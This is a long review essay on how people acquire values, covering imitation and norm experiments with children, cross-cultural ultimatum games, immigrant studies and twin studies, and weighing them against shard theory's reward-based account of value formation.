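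Schmidt and Tomasello, in *Young Children Enforce Social Norms* (2012), think that children enforce norms because they identify with their group and want to preserve its way of doing things. If so, a child may value a norm only because her group holds it, and might drop it quickly if she joined another group.

Following a norm when alone, or giving something up to uphold it, would be stronger evidence that a child values it. Some six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish a person who divides resources unequally between two others. But by that age, most children have had years of praise for sharing and scolding for grabbing. The studies that best rule out a history of reward use new actions and very young children, and they mostly measure whether children know a norm. The evidence that children will make sacrifices for a norm comes from older children, whose history of reward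 nobody has recorded. Reward theorists can therefore accept all of these findings if they allow that children learn what the norms are by some process other than reward.

### Three models of copying

With adults, researchers can measure how watching others affects behavior, one choice at a time. *The actions of others act as a pseudo-reward to drive imitation* (Najar, Bonnet and colleagues, 2020) compared three ways that seeing someone else's choice might influence the observer.

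Under *decision biasing*, the observer becomes more likely to make the same choice next time, but her opinion of the options doesn't change. In *model-based imitation*, she works out what the other person values, keeps a separate record of it, and consults that record when she chooses. In *value shaping*, watching directly raises the value that she herself assigns to the act:

*Q*(*d*) ← *Q*(*d*) + *α*ᵢ[1 − *Q*(*d*)]

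Here *d* is the act she saw, *Q*(*d*) is how good she expects it to be, and *α*ᵢ is how strongly she learns from watching. This is the prediction-error rule with the reward set to 1, so she learns as if she had done the act herself and been rewarded for it.

The researchers tested the models in two experiments, in which 24 and 44 people repeatedly chose between two symbols. The better symbol won a point 70% of the time in the first experiment and 60% in the second. Participants sometimes saw another player's choice, but never whether it had won. They believed the other player was another participant, though a computer generated the choices. A skilled player picked the better symbol 80% of the time and an unskilled one 20%.

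When the player was skilled, value shaping explained people's choices best in both experiments. Decision biasing failed because it predicts that a demonstration will influence the next choice more than the one after, and people showed no such decline. When the player was unskilled, a model without copying explained choices best. Value shaping also explained choices best in a third dataset, from 302 people.

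This is decent evidence that watching can change what an act is worth to someone, even if she gets no reward and sees nobody else get one. But Najar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from such a simple task whether a demonstration adds a reward, raises a stored value or directly strengthens the tendency to choose the act. Copying a skilled player was also a good way to win points, whereas a girl watching her uncle wash his hands has no points to win and no success rate by which to check her community's norms.

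The participants gave their own results more weight than the other player's choices. A refined version of the model, in which people copy more from someone whose choices they already agree with, fit their behavior even better. If norms work the same way, people will easily absorb norms that suit their existing tastes and copy least when a norm requires them to want something they dislike.

### Is agreeing with others a reward?

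A shard theorist might say that value shaping is ordinary reinforcement in which matching other people is the reward. Brain scans seem to support this, since finding out that others agree activates the ventral striatum, which also responds to food and money. But *Reward and Imitation in Social Conformity* (Mauter and Liljeholm, 2026) points out that this region also responds to novelty and to unpleasant events, so its activity doesn't show that agreement feels good.

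Two studies with 359 people looked for the reward in behaviour instead. Online groups of three chose at the same time between abstract shapes, and each person then saw the payoffs for both shapes and the other two people's choices. Both shapes' payoffs came from the same distribution, so the others' choices gave no information about which shape was better. People were still more likely to repeat a losing choice if both of the others had made it too.

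If agreement is rewarding in the way that money is, some of its appeal should transfer to whatever reliably accompanies it, as the appeal of sugar water transferred to the rats' visual cue. Mauter and Liljeholm tested this by giving both shapes a background colour that depended on whether the participant had won and how many others had agreed with her. In the first study, participants came to rate the colours that accompanied wins as more pleasant, but agreement had no such effect. Participants in both studies showed no preference for colours that had accompanied agreement. A model in which people copy others without finding it rewarding also fitted their choices better than one in which agreement is a reward.

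The result is evidence against the idea that conforming is always rewarding. But even money changed the ratings only slightly, so the method could easily have missed a weaker pleasure from conforming. Agreeing with two strangers on a screen is also very different from pleasing a father. The finding therefore barely weakens the case for Byrnes's Approval Reward, which should be strongest for friends and idols.

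Copying may also be rewarding in itself. Triesch (2013), in *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*, suggests that a learner builds a model of the sights and sounds involved when she watches someone else act. When she then does the same thing herself, her brain can encode the results efficiently and generates a reward for doing so. On this hypothesis, the girl at the sink gets a reward from her own brain that other people cannot observe. An account that can always appeal to such rewards is very hard to refute, so a test like the one with the colours is valuable even if it is not very sensitive.

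### Learning to like chili

Chili burns the mouth, and small children dislike it. *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans* (Rozin and Schiller, 1980) examines how people in a Mexican village and American students come to enjoy it. In the village, small children weren't made to eat chili, but they saw their older relatives eat it every day, and within a few years they were adding it to their own food. People who ate chili regularly were only slightly less sensitive to the burn, so they had come to like a sensation they once disliked. Dogs and pigs in the village often ate chili in leftovers but didn't come to prefer it, so repeated exposure, even with food, is not enough to create the preference.

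Value shaping alone doesn't explain this. Suppose a girl's estimate for chili starts at −1, each bite feels like −1, and she learns at a rate of 0.3 from her own bites and 0.1 from watching. If she sees one relative eat chili for every bite she takes, her estimate never rises above about −0.46. If she sees four, it settles into a cycle, rising to about 0.27 before each bite and falling to −0.11 after it. She would keep eating chili because her family does, but regret it each time. To end up like the villagers, she also has to start experiencing the burn differently.

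Rozin and Schiller considered several ways people could come to like the burn of chili. One is that they learn it is harmless and start to enjoy it as they might enjoy the fear on a roller coaster. Another is that they come to like it because it accompanies good food and good company. A shard theorist would favour the second explanation and might add that eating like the adults is rewarding. The chili case shows how far a learned preference can depart from an innate response, but it can't show that people learn to like things without reward, because family meals contain so many rewards.

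Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, argues that experience can dramatically change the value of innate rewards and punishments but is unlikely to erase it. Chili seems to fit this claim. People who love it have come to enjoy the burn in a meal, but they may still sweat and gasp, and nobody enjoys having it in their eyes. Someone who knew only that the burn is innately unpleasant would wrongly predict that people avoid spicy food.

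### An evolved norm psychology or a learned one

Some researchers think that humans have evolved mental machinery specifically for norms. In 2006, the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed an influential version of this view, in which an innate system handles the norms people learn from their culture. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, an acquisition mechanism detects signs that a norm exists, infers what the norm is and passes it to an execution mechanism. The execution mechanism stores the norm in a database, detects situations where it applies, and motivates the person to follow it and to punish those who don't.

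On this view, the girl needs no history of reward to care about washing her hands, because the rule motivates her once it is in the database. Cultural evolution could then explain *V* with very little help from reinforcement, because *R* would include a device that makes people want whatever their community prescribes. Turner's argument about the fear of death poses a problem for this device, since genes would need a way to find the learned rules in the brain. A dedicated database might solve this problem by keeping the rules in a predictable place, but nobody has found such a database.

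Supporters of an innate system for norms point out that every known society has norms and that children enforce them early, often without being taught to. People also cooperate in anonymous games played only once. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, replies that none of this requires an innate system. Societies that face similar problems could arrive at similar solutions. Early development is evidence of innateness only if children haven't yet had the chance to learn, and adults constantly reveal what they approve of. For example, Western parents reading a picture book with a child talk more about fairness when explaining why people should help members of their own group than when the book is about outsiders.

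Heyes argues that norms at first depend on general learning processes that humans share with many other animals. For example, a Victorian child gets smiles for standing up when an adult comes in. After enough repetition, she stands up out of habit, and the feeling of standing in that situation becomes rewarding, so she no longer needs the smiles. This simple account of how a norm could become internalised relies on the same kind of learned reinforcer that Pope added to shard theory.

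Children later learn to think explicitly about what people ought to do. They build this ability out of reasoning and an understanding of other minds, through conversation and other social contact. Heyes calls this ability a cognitive gadget, a special-purpose way of thinking that children learn from their culture, as they learn to read. Heyes uses research on the fear of snakes to answer the common objection that evolution would eventually have made such a useful gadget innate. Genes make snakes attract attention, but people learn about snakes and flowers by the same process.

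Heyes deliberately gives the puppet studies a simple explanation. Familiar events are pleasant and surprising ones unpleasant, and toddlers have already learned that "No!" and "Stop!" change what other people do. A child who has just seen an adult put an object in one place is unsettled when the puppet puts it somewhere else, and tries to restore what she expected.

This explanation works well for studies with a single demonstration, but less well for Rakoczy and colleagues' second experiment. The children already knew how to build with blocks, and Max did it in both conditions, so familiarity can't explain why they protested more in one. Heyes could reply that Max's announcement led the children to expect daxing, so building surprised them. But then the children must have learned within minutes what the word "dax" commits a player to, which is quite close to understanding a rule.

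Heyes has better evidence that people don't separate what is right from what is common. In one study, researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that members of a group usually listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave explanations such as "that's not allowed". Children and adults even disapprove of animals that are unusual for their species. A system designed to detect norms ought to respond to signs of approval rather than frequency. Those who think people have such a system can answer that common behaviour is often a good guide to what a community requires, though Heyes objects that they would need to show when such mistakes were useful to our ancestors.

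Heyes proposes experiments that could separate the two views:

- Researchers could reward children for copying unlikely models, such as younger children, outsiders or someone who moved an object carelessly. If general learning is responsible for copying, children should pick this up easily. If an innate drive to act like their group is responsible, they should find it difficult or impossible.
- They could make the puppet's "wrong" action as familiar as the adult's. If protest comes from surprise, it should decline.
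- They could first reward children for doing the opposite of what an adult does. If general learning explains protest, children should then object when the puppet *matches* the adult. If protest comes from explicit rules, these changes should make little difference.

The last test has a complication because, as Ho and colleagues' work on praise suggests, a child may take a reward as a message. If an experimenter gives her a sticker for doing the opposite of what the adult did, she may conclude that the rule of this game is to do the opposite. An innate norm system could store that rule too, and she would protest just as Heyes predicts. The rewards would have to not look like teaching, perhaps by coming from a machine that seems to dispense them for no reason.

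Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, doubt that either side is right about norms in general. They expect the mechanisms to vary between norms and between people. One person may avoid pork out of disgust and another because of an explicit belief about divine law, and neither the disgust nor the belief has much to do with why they both queue at a shop. Their view fits the variety of cases, but it could also fit almost any experimental result, so it needs specific predictions about which norms depend on which mechanisms.

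Shard theory benefits more if Heyes is right, because reward and prediction would then account for most early learning, as Pope and Turner assume, and culture would supply the concepts their essay left out.

### Whether children can absorb kindness

In a 2025 exchange with Byrnes, a commenter used Heyes's ideas to question the role of reward. Byrnes had claimed that people imitate others because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from reward. The commenter brought up object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. Babies develop it at around 8 to 12 months, and they don't seem to learn it for any reward. The commenter suggested that they absorb it from a culture in which everyone takes it for granted. If children absorb kindness in the same way, it might be sturdier than a reward-based account implies.

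Byrnes doubted the example. No child has grown up among adults who think hidden objects stop existing, so nobody can know that culture teaches children that objects persist. He also cited a study in which newly hatched chicks that had never met another animal behaved as if objects persist.

His main objection was that kindness is different. There is no culture where people are kind and honest because it has never occurred to them that they could be mean or dishonest. People everywhere know they have the option, so each time they deal with someone, they choose according to what they want, all things considered.

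Byrnes added that people copy others for two reasons. They may already want something and learn how to get it, as when someone who wants an apple sees a friend take one from a cabinet and goes to the same cabinet. They may also come to want something new, as when a boy with no interest in skateboarding wants to try it because all the cool kids at school have started. Byrnes attributes this new desire to innate social instincts. The commenter largely conceded the point, but still wondered whether early imitation might shape the social drives themselves.

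Byrnes's argument is convincing for kindness, because every small child has both shared a toy and snatched one. It is weaker for norms whose alternatives seldom come to mind. Most people have never considered how far to stand from a friend when talking. A girl in a village where nobody keeps pigs or mentions pork might avoid it all her life without wanting to, because she has never thought of it as food. Her avoidance would be the kind of default the commenter had in mind. If she then moved to a city and a neighbour offered her a bacon sandwich, she would have to decide whether to eat it, and never having seen anyone eat pork wouldn't determine her choice. She might refuse because the meat seemed strange, or accept because she liked the neighbour.

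## Differences in values between societies

If children take their values from the people around them, adults from different societies should value different things. Asking adults what they value is a weak test, since people can claim to be generous without giving anything away. Researchers have therefore often given people real money and watched how they divide it.

### The ultimatum game in small-scale societies

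In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives a sum of money to two people who never learn each other's identity. One of them, the proposer, offers the other a share. If the other person accepts, each keeps their part. Otherwise, neither gets anything. They play only once. University students most often offer half, with an average offer between 40% and 45%, and they refuse an offer of 20% about half the time. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing.

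In 1996, Henrich found that the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, offered 26% of the money on average in the ultimatum game, and most often 15%. They refused only one of 21 offers. Students in Los Angeles offered 48% under the same procedure. Until then, a universal sense of fairness had seemed a reasonable explanation for how people played, because students in Pittsburgh, Jerusalem, Tokyo, Ljubljana and Yogyakarta had all played much alike.

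*"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) compared how people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers, including the Machiguenga, played the ultimatum game for at least a day's wages. The average offer ranged from about 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. The Aché of Paraguay accepted all 51 offers, while the Hadza of Tanzania refused almost a quarter of theirs. Among the Au and the Gnau of Papua New Guinea, many people offered more than half, and many recipients refused such offers.

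Some of these results resemble everyday life in the societies studied. When a Lamalera crew brings in a large catch, one person carefully cuts it into shares fixed by custom. Among the Au and Gnau, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, so people often refuse large gifts. The Hadza share meat partly because they fear gossip and ostracism, and hunters sometimes wait until nightfall to sneak it into camp. These parallels are plausible, but an anthropologist who knows a society well could probably find a custom to match almost any result.

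The researchers also tried something more systematic. Before analysing the offers, they ranked the societies by how much people's livelihoods depend on cooperating outside the immediate family (*C*). They also gave each society a score for market integration (*M*), which took in the size of its settlements and its political complexity. The equation that best fits the averages is:

mean offer = 0.261 + 0.021*C* + 0.012*M*

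The equation gives about 52% for Lamalera (*C* = 7, *M* = 9) and about 34% for the Machiguenga (*C* = 1, *M* = 4.5). It ranks the two correctly but misses both average offers by several points. Together, *C* and *M* account for 47% of the variation in average offers across the societies studied. A player's age, sex, wealth and schooling did not consistently predict what the player offered.

*Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and colleagues, 2010) describes a second round of experiments with 15 populations, ten of them new. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 25% to 51%. This time the researchers measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that were bought. They also used the dictator game, in which the second player has to accept whatever the first one gives, so nobody gives out of fear of refusal.

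In the dictator game, people in a community that bought all its food gave about 17 percentage points more than people in one that bought none, after adjusting for factors such as age, income and wealth. Christians and Muslims gave about 6 points more than people who followed a local religion or none. In the ultimatum game, each difference was about 10 points. When the researchers adjusted for continent, the link with markets remained, but the link with religion disappeared. About 89% of participants were Christian or Muslim, which left few others to compare them with.

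Neither round shows whether markets lead people to treat strangers fairly or whether people who already treat strangers fairly find it easier to trade. Henrich and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that they could not tell which.

### When children begin to share like local adults

If these differences come from learning, they should be small among young children and grow with age. In *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies*, House, Silk and colleagues (2013) looked for this pattern in 326 children aged 3 to 14 from six societies, including Aka foragers in the Central African Republic, Himba herders in Namibia and families in Los Angeles.

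Each child sat opposite another child and chose between two trays of food. In the costly game, the chooser could take two rewards and leave the other child with none, or choose one reward for each of them. In the free game, the chooser got one reward either way and decided only whether the other child got one too.

In the game where children could be generous without giving anything up, they became more generous with age in all six societies, and the societies differed little. In the game where generosity meant giving something up, children in all six became less generous as they approached middle childhood. The societies then diverged, as older children moved towards what adults in their own society did.

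The younger children may already have known the local norm without following it. House and colleagues cite an American study in which three- and four-year-olds said that they and others should share equally, but children didn't do so until they were about seven or eight. Unlike the puppet studies, that study separates knowing a norm from caring about it.

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019) tried to connect sharing to norms more directly in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*. They had 833 children and 255 adults in eight societies choose between an equal split and a selfish option, this time with an absent, anonymous partner. Everyone first watched a short video in which a local adult commented on the two options. In the video for adult participants, the speaker said both were fine. Adults in seven of the societies then watched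 two more videos, one presenting the equal split as right and the other the selfish option, and said which was more correct.

Adults were more likely to share if they thought sharing was right, and also if more people in their society thought so. But people gave their opinions after choosing and may have been justifying what they had just done, which weakens both links as evidence. Among children who had heard that both options were fine, choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and did so reliably from about ten. The researchers couldn't tell whether the children were following what adults do or what adults consider right, since the two are correlated.

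In six of the societies, other children watched the generous or the selfish video before choosing. The generous video multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3, and the selfish video cut them to a little over a third. If 30% of a group of children would otherwise have shared, about 65% would share after the generous video and about 14% after the selfish one. The effect developed in much the same way in all six societies, although it appeared by the age of four in Berlin and Phoenix and a few years later in the other four.

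These children changed their behaviour after a few sentences from an adult on a screen. Nobody rewarded them for sharing, and it meant giving up half of what they could have had. The change was too quick for reward to have built a new value. But a child whom adults have praised for years for doing as she is told would behave the same way, and House and colleagues suspect that the youngest children in Berlin and Phoenix simply took the video as a statement of what adults wanted. The experiment also measured only one choice, made soon after the video, so it doesn't show that any child came to value sharing.

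### Different norms or different payoffs

Societies differ in which behavior is rewarded, as well as in what people teach. A Lamalera whaler depends on his crew, and if he cheats them they may not take him out again. A Machiguenga family produces nearly everything it needs and loses little by ignoring people outside it. Even if nobody in either society mentioned fairness, people could learn from rewards to be generous in one and not in the other.

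The 2005 equation can't separate the effects of norms from those of payoffs, because *C* measures the payoff to cooperation. Henrich and colleagues think both that people acquire values from others and that the tasks people do for a living shape what they value.

The payoffs that shape people's offers needn't be those of the game. The Hadza offered 33% on average in the ultimatum game and 20% in the dictator game, where nobody can refuse the money, so fear of refusal explains only part of what they gave. In the second round, the links with markets and religion stayed the same when the researchers adjusted for how readily each population punished low offers. People seem to bring something they learned elsewhere to the game, as a shard theorist would expect.

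The Achuar and Quichua of Conambo, in Ecuador, are a better comparison because they are neighbours who make their living in similar ways and often intermarry. They have the same score for *C* and nearly the same for *M*, so the equation predicts an offer of about 31% for both. The experimenter paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of a refusal. The Achuar offered 43% and the Quichua 25%. This difference favours inherited norms over payoffs as the explanation, though there were only about 15 proposers from each group.

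Other comparisons support an explanation based on present circumstances. The Torguud and the Kazakhs of Mongolia have very different histories, but both live by herding, and they offered 35% and 36%. Similar work may have produced similar values, but the two traditions could also happen to agree, and only ten pairs played in each group. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40%, while those in the smaller camps offered 27%. People move freely between camps and bring their upbringing with them, so the camp they live in now seems to matter.

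The Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya, show how norms and circumstances can work together. They also played a public goods game, in which people contribute to a common fund that the experimenter increases and divides equally. They immediately recognised it as a *harambee*, a collection for something like a road or a school, and called it "the harambee game". The Orma expect richer households to give more to a real harambee, and richer players gave more in the game. But richer players didn't offer more in the ultimatum game, which had reminded nobody of a harambee. What the Orma give therefore depends on which familiar situation the game resembles, as shard theory would predict, and not just on a general level of generosity. But the rule that the rich should give more is Orma custom.

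Children can also learn from events that nobody intended as lessons. House and colleagues cite research finding that children who experienced civil war between the ages of 7 and 12 became markedly more egalitarian in costly sharing tasks, while those who experienced it between 3 and 6 didn't. In middle childhood, costly sharing may therefore respond to experience in general, not only to norms.

### The daughters of immigrants

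Economists can hold many of the payoffs constant by comparing children of immigrants within one country. In *Culture*, Fernández and Fogli (2009) studied married women in the 1970 US census who were born in America to immigrant parents. These women lived under the same national laws and economic institutions, but their families came from countries with different ideas about what wives should do.

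Comparing the women by country of ancestry alone would show that the groups differ, but not why. Fernández (2013), in *Culture and Women's Work*, calls the country label "a bit of a 'black box'". The researchers instead used past figures from each country of ancestry for how many women worked and how many children they had. Those figures reflect the country's economy and laws as well as its beliefs, but its economy and laws no longer applied to women living in the United States, so any remaining influence should come from beliefs and preferences.

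Fernández and Fogli found that women in the United States whose families came from countries where more women had worked were more likely to work themselves, and that women whose families came from high-fertility countries had more children. Both patterns held after adjusting for the women's education and their husbands' characteristics, and Fernández and Fogli argue that unmeasured skills are unlikely to explain them. Children of immigrants also pick up American habits, which weakens the influence of ancestry, so a positive result is more informative than a negative one would have been.

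Suppose two women live on the same street and could take the same job at the same wage. One woman's mother is delighted when she takes it, while the other's mother asks who will look after the children. Both women get the same rewards from the employer but different ones from their families. The study is good evidence that people inherit some of the content of their values from places whose economies no longer affect them. It doesn't show how their families passed it on. The daughters could have learned from their mothers' approval, from watching them, or from listening to them talk. The design also can't separate upbringing from genes, though genes seem an unlikely reason for countries to differ in how many wives have jobs.

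Fernández and Fogli (2005), in an earlier version of *Culture*, found that ancestry had more influence where members of an ethnic group tended to live in the same neighbourhoods. Bisin and Verdier's formula gives one reason. A child's chance of acquiring a value is *P* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*q*, where *d* is the probability that her parents pass it on directly and *q* is the share of people around her who hold it. If *d* is 0.3, her chance is about 34% when 5% of those people hold the value and 65% when half of them do. The neighbourhood finding suggests that people outside the family help pass on values, but they could do so by approving of a young woman's choices or just by letting her see how other women live.

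### What most countries agree on

Large surveys show much smaller differences in values between societies than these studies might suggest. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) used three datasets, each with a different measure of values, covering 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and concluded that strong claims about culture determining people's values are wrong.

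In the ultimatum game, offers differ noticeably between societies but much more among people within them. In the 2005 study, the society a person came from accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. The average squared gap between two people's offers was about 88% as large within a society as between societies. Average offers in some societies were as far apart as 26% and 57%, but people in many societies offered half.

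People in different countries also tend to rank values in a similar order. In 2001, Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi reported that people in most nations gave high priority to benevolence, meaning concern for the people close to them, and low priority to power. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand already had the order of priorities typical of adults.

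One possible reason is that people everywhere are born with much the same *R*. Warmth, food and company are rewarding to nearly all children, who usually get them from a few people close by, so shards for those people's welfare could form in any society. Another possible reason is that all societies face some of the same problems, such as raising children and keeping quarrels from escalating. People who admired power above kindness would be hard to live with, so traditions may have arrived at the same ranking independently. Both explanations predict a shared ranking, and the children's study doesn't help choose between them, because a seven-year-old has already had years of both reward and teaching.

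Agreement between countries also doesn't mean people learn little from one another, since every society may teach its children to be kind. A single country can contain several cultures. An ultra-Orthodox family in New York and its secular neighbours all count as Americans, so any differences in what their communities taught them appear in the surveys as variation within one country.

The surveys also measure such broad values that they miss much of the cultural detail. A Jew who refuses pork and a Hindu who refuses beef might both answer that tradition is very important to them, even though neither would accept the other's rule about meat.

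In House and colleagues' 2013 study, children from different societies behaved similarly when they could be generous without giving up food, and diverged when generosity meant giving some up. The surveys may resemble the first situation, since people can say they value benevolence without giving anything up. People in most places may want those around them to do well, while their societies differ in how much they expect a person to give up, and for whom. Researchers could test this by giving the same people in several societies a values questionnaire and a game in which sharing means giving up something of their own. If the idea is right, the society a person comes from should account for more of the variation in the game than in the questionnaire.

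## Twin studies and the influence of parents

Most of the variation in people's values is among members of the same society. Parents may explain some of this variation, since children tend to share their views, but parents also pass on their genes. *Attachment and Political Personality are Heritable and Distinct Systems* points out that much classic work on how childhood affects trust, altruism and ideology relied on resemblance between parents and children, some of which may come from shared genes. Twin studies try to separate the influence of genes from the influence of parents' views.

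### Comparing identical and fraternal twins

Identical twins have the same genes. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time, so if identical twins are more alike in some value than fraternal twins, genes probably contribute to differences between people in that value.

Researchers conventionally divide the variation in a trait into three parts. *A* is the genetic part, or heritability. *C* is the shared environment, meaning anything other than genes that makes twins in the same family alike. *E* is everything else, including errors of measurement. If *I* is the correlation between identical twins and *F* the correlation between fraternal twins, then:

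*I* = *A* + *C*

*F* = *A*/2 + *C*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves half of *A*, so *A* = 2(*I* − *F*). It follows that *C* = 2*F* − *I* and *E* = 1 − *I*.

Suppose a questionnaire measures how much people value tradition, and the scores correlate at 0.45 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Then genes (*A*) account for 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 40% of the variation, the shared environment (*C*) for 2 × 0.25 − 0.45 = 5%, and other things (*E*) for 1 − 0.45 = 55%. These figures describe differences between the people in the sample, so they don't mean that genes produced 40% of any one person's respect for tradition. The 55% includes experience, but also errors such as misread questions and chance in how each brain develops.

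The method assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects the trait. Felson (2014) notes that identical twins are well known to have more similar environments, but that there is little evidence that this makes them turn out more alike, which is why behaviour geneticists have usually accepted the assumption. Even a small violation would change the estimates, though. If similar treatment added 0.05 to the identical twins' correlation in the example, the true genetic share would be 30% and the shared environment's 10%.

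It also assumes that people don't choose partners who resemble them, but in politics they clearly do. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a meta-analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58. When similar people have children together, fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences, and the usual formulas count some of this genetic resemblance as an effect of the home. If fraternal twins in the example shared 55% instead of 50%, genes would account for about 44% of the variation and the shared environment for less than 1%.

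A third assumption, that the effects of different genes add up, can be wrong. Some effects depend on particular combinations of genes, which identical twins always share and fraternal twins often don't. The formulas then err in the opposite direction, overstating the genetic share and understating the shared environment. Researchers can reduce these errors by also studying the twins' parents and other siblings, as Kandler and colleagues did.

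### Values, religion and politics at different ages

Twito and Knafo-Noam reviewed all the published twin studies of human values in *Beyond culture and the family* (2020). They grouped the values on two scales: concern for others versus concern for one's own success and power, and openness to change versus conservation. These are abstract goals, so they are values in the narrow sense. In most studies and for most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. Statistically significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment generally had weaker effects. The range probably makes values look somewhat more heritable than they are, because it leaves out non-significant estimates, which tend to be lower.

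Parents seem to matter more while their children are young. Koenig, McGue and colleagues asked adult twins how religious they were and how religious they had been when growing up. For the earlier period, the correlations were 0.69 for identical twins and 0.59 for fraternal twins. For the present, they were 0.62 and 0.42. The researchers estimated that genes accounted for 12% of the variation in adolescence and 44% in adulthood, while the shared environment's share fell from 56% to 18%. Memory may exaggerate the contrast, because two adults who remember going to church every Sunday with their parents may both conclude that they were religious then.

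Political attitudes show a similar pattern. Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time*, found no genetic influence on the political attitudes of twins questioned before adulthood. The influence of the shared family environment grew markedly between the ages of 9 and 17. In the early twenties, a sizeable genetic influence appeared among people who had left their parents' home, and it stayed about the same for the rest of adult life. The adult figures came from different twins, so generational differences could explain some of the contrast.

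Other studies don't fit this pattern so well. *Familial Resemblance in Religiousness in a Secular Society* surveyed 2,237 Danish twins born between 1970 and 1989. On most measures of religiousness, both identical and fraternal twins were very similar to their co-twins, which indicates that the shared environment has a large influence even among adults. Growing up in a devout family may make more of a difference in a country where few people are devout.

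Kandler and colleagues studied twins from 1,440 German families, who were about 15, 21 or 27 years old. They expected genetic influence to increase with age for both authoritarianism, here meaning a preference for order, obedience and established conventions, and support for hierarchy between social groups. It didn't increase significantly for either. For authoritarianism, the influence of surroundings that twins share with each other but not with their other siblings increased instead. It was negligible at 15 and significant among the adults. They suggest this is because twins have friends in common and talk to each other more about politics once they can vote. Their scales had only four questions each, and the study may have been too small to detect modest changes in genetic influence. They also measured each age group only once, so the 27-year-olds may differ from the 15-year-olds because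 they grew up in different years.

The German study also shows that genes and upbringing can push a child in the same direction. An authoritarian mother may give her son genes that incline him towards obedience and also take him to a strict church. After correction for measurement error, this link between genes and home environment accounted for about 17% of the variation in authoritarianism.

### Miller's case against shard theory

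Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2022 that findings from behaviour genetics refute shard theory as Pope and Turner presented it. He called it a relatively "blank slate" theory, in which people start with little more than an ability to learn and a few simple pleasures and pains. If everyone started with the same simple reward circuitry, differences in values would have to come from family, culture and other experiences. But a 2015 meta-analysis of 17,804 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins found an average heritability of 49%, and the shared environment typically mattered very little.

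Miller's second argument was about how heritability changes with age. He took shard theory to imply that genes set up the reward system before birth and experience then takes over, so heritability should decline as people grow up. But the heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. He also cited studies showing that genes influence the wiring of the whole cortex, which he thought contradicted shard theory's assumption that the cortex starts out locally random.

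Pope was surprised that anyone had read the theory this way. He guessed that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Miller's argument works only if *R*, in the notation used earlier, is the same in everyone, and Pope saw no reason why it should be. He pointed to the domestication of foxes, which he thought could not have worked unless foxes already varied genetically in what they found rewarding. A person whose circuitry responds strongly to sugar will probably come to like sweets more than her neighbour, even if no gene specifies a liking for ice cream.

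Pope also thought that shard theory could explain why heritability rises with age. A reward system keeps working throughout life. When programmers train an artificial agent by reinforcement, it acts at random at first, so its behaviour doesn't yet depend on what they reward. The longer they train it, the more its behaviour depends on the reward. Two children with different reward circuitry might likewise behave much the same at first and become less alike as they get older.

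Pope answered that genes can influence how neurons in the cortex tend to connect without determining what any of them will store. Similarly, programmers can set a network's random starting weights in several ways, and the choice affects how the network learns. Pope's reply concedes that genes can affect values through the learning process *L* as well as through reward. But it doesn't require genes to locate a learned concept in the brain, which Turner had argued they could not do.

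The replies answer the objection that heritability refutes shard theory, but they don't show that heritability supports it. Pope said that the theory doesn't strongly predict any particular level of heritability and probably rules out only extreme genetic determinism. A heritability of 20% or 70% would have fit the theory nearly as well as 50%.

Miller's better objection was that shard theorists don't ask what a preference evolved to do. He argued that genes can rely on things nearly every child encounters. Lungs need oxygen to grow properly, but it would be odd to say they learn their shape from the air. In the same way, sexual jealousy might have evolved to develop reliably in a normal social world. This is close to Pope's account of the rats, in which the genes depended on the rats learning where the salt was. The remaining disagreement is about how many human preferences develop this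 way. An overall heritability figure can't settle it, because a preference that everyone develops would have a heritability of about zero, however much evolution had contributed to it.

### Religion in general and one religion in particular

Filan put the same problem to Pope on AXRP. He guessed that twins who grow up in different adoptive families would go to church about equally often, and asked how genes could cause this if they specify only rewards for things like glucose and smiles. His guess was reasonable, since according to Discover Magazine's *Heritability of religiosity*, the psychologist Thomas Bouchard's studies of twins raised apart found that religiosity has a heritability of about 0.5.

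Pope admitted this was one of the harder cases. He suggested that, besides making awe more rewarding, genes could bias people towards religion through any simple sensory signal that is more common during worship than at other times. He thought genes have much less effect on which religion someone follows, calling this "one of the least genetically and most culturally influenced factors".

This suggests a test that could count against shard theory. If the theory is right, values should be more heritable the more closely they follow a signal that innate circuits can detect. Enthusiasm for worship should be fairly heritable, and denomination hardly at all. Among Jews who keep the food laws, twin studies might find a genetic influence on how strongly people recoil from pork, but their genes should not explain why pork is the forbidden meat.

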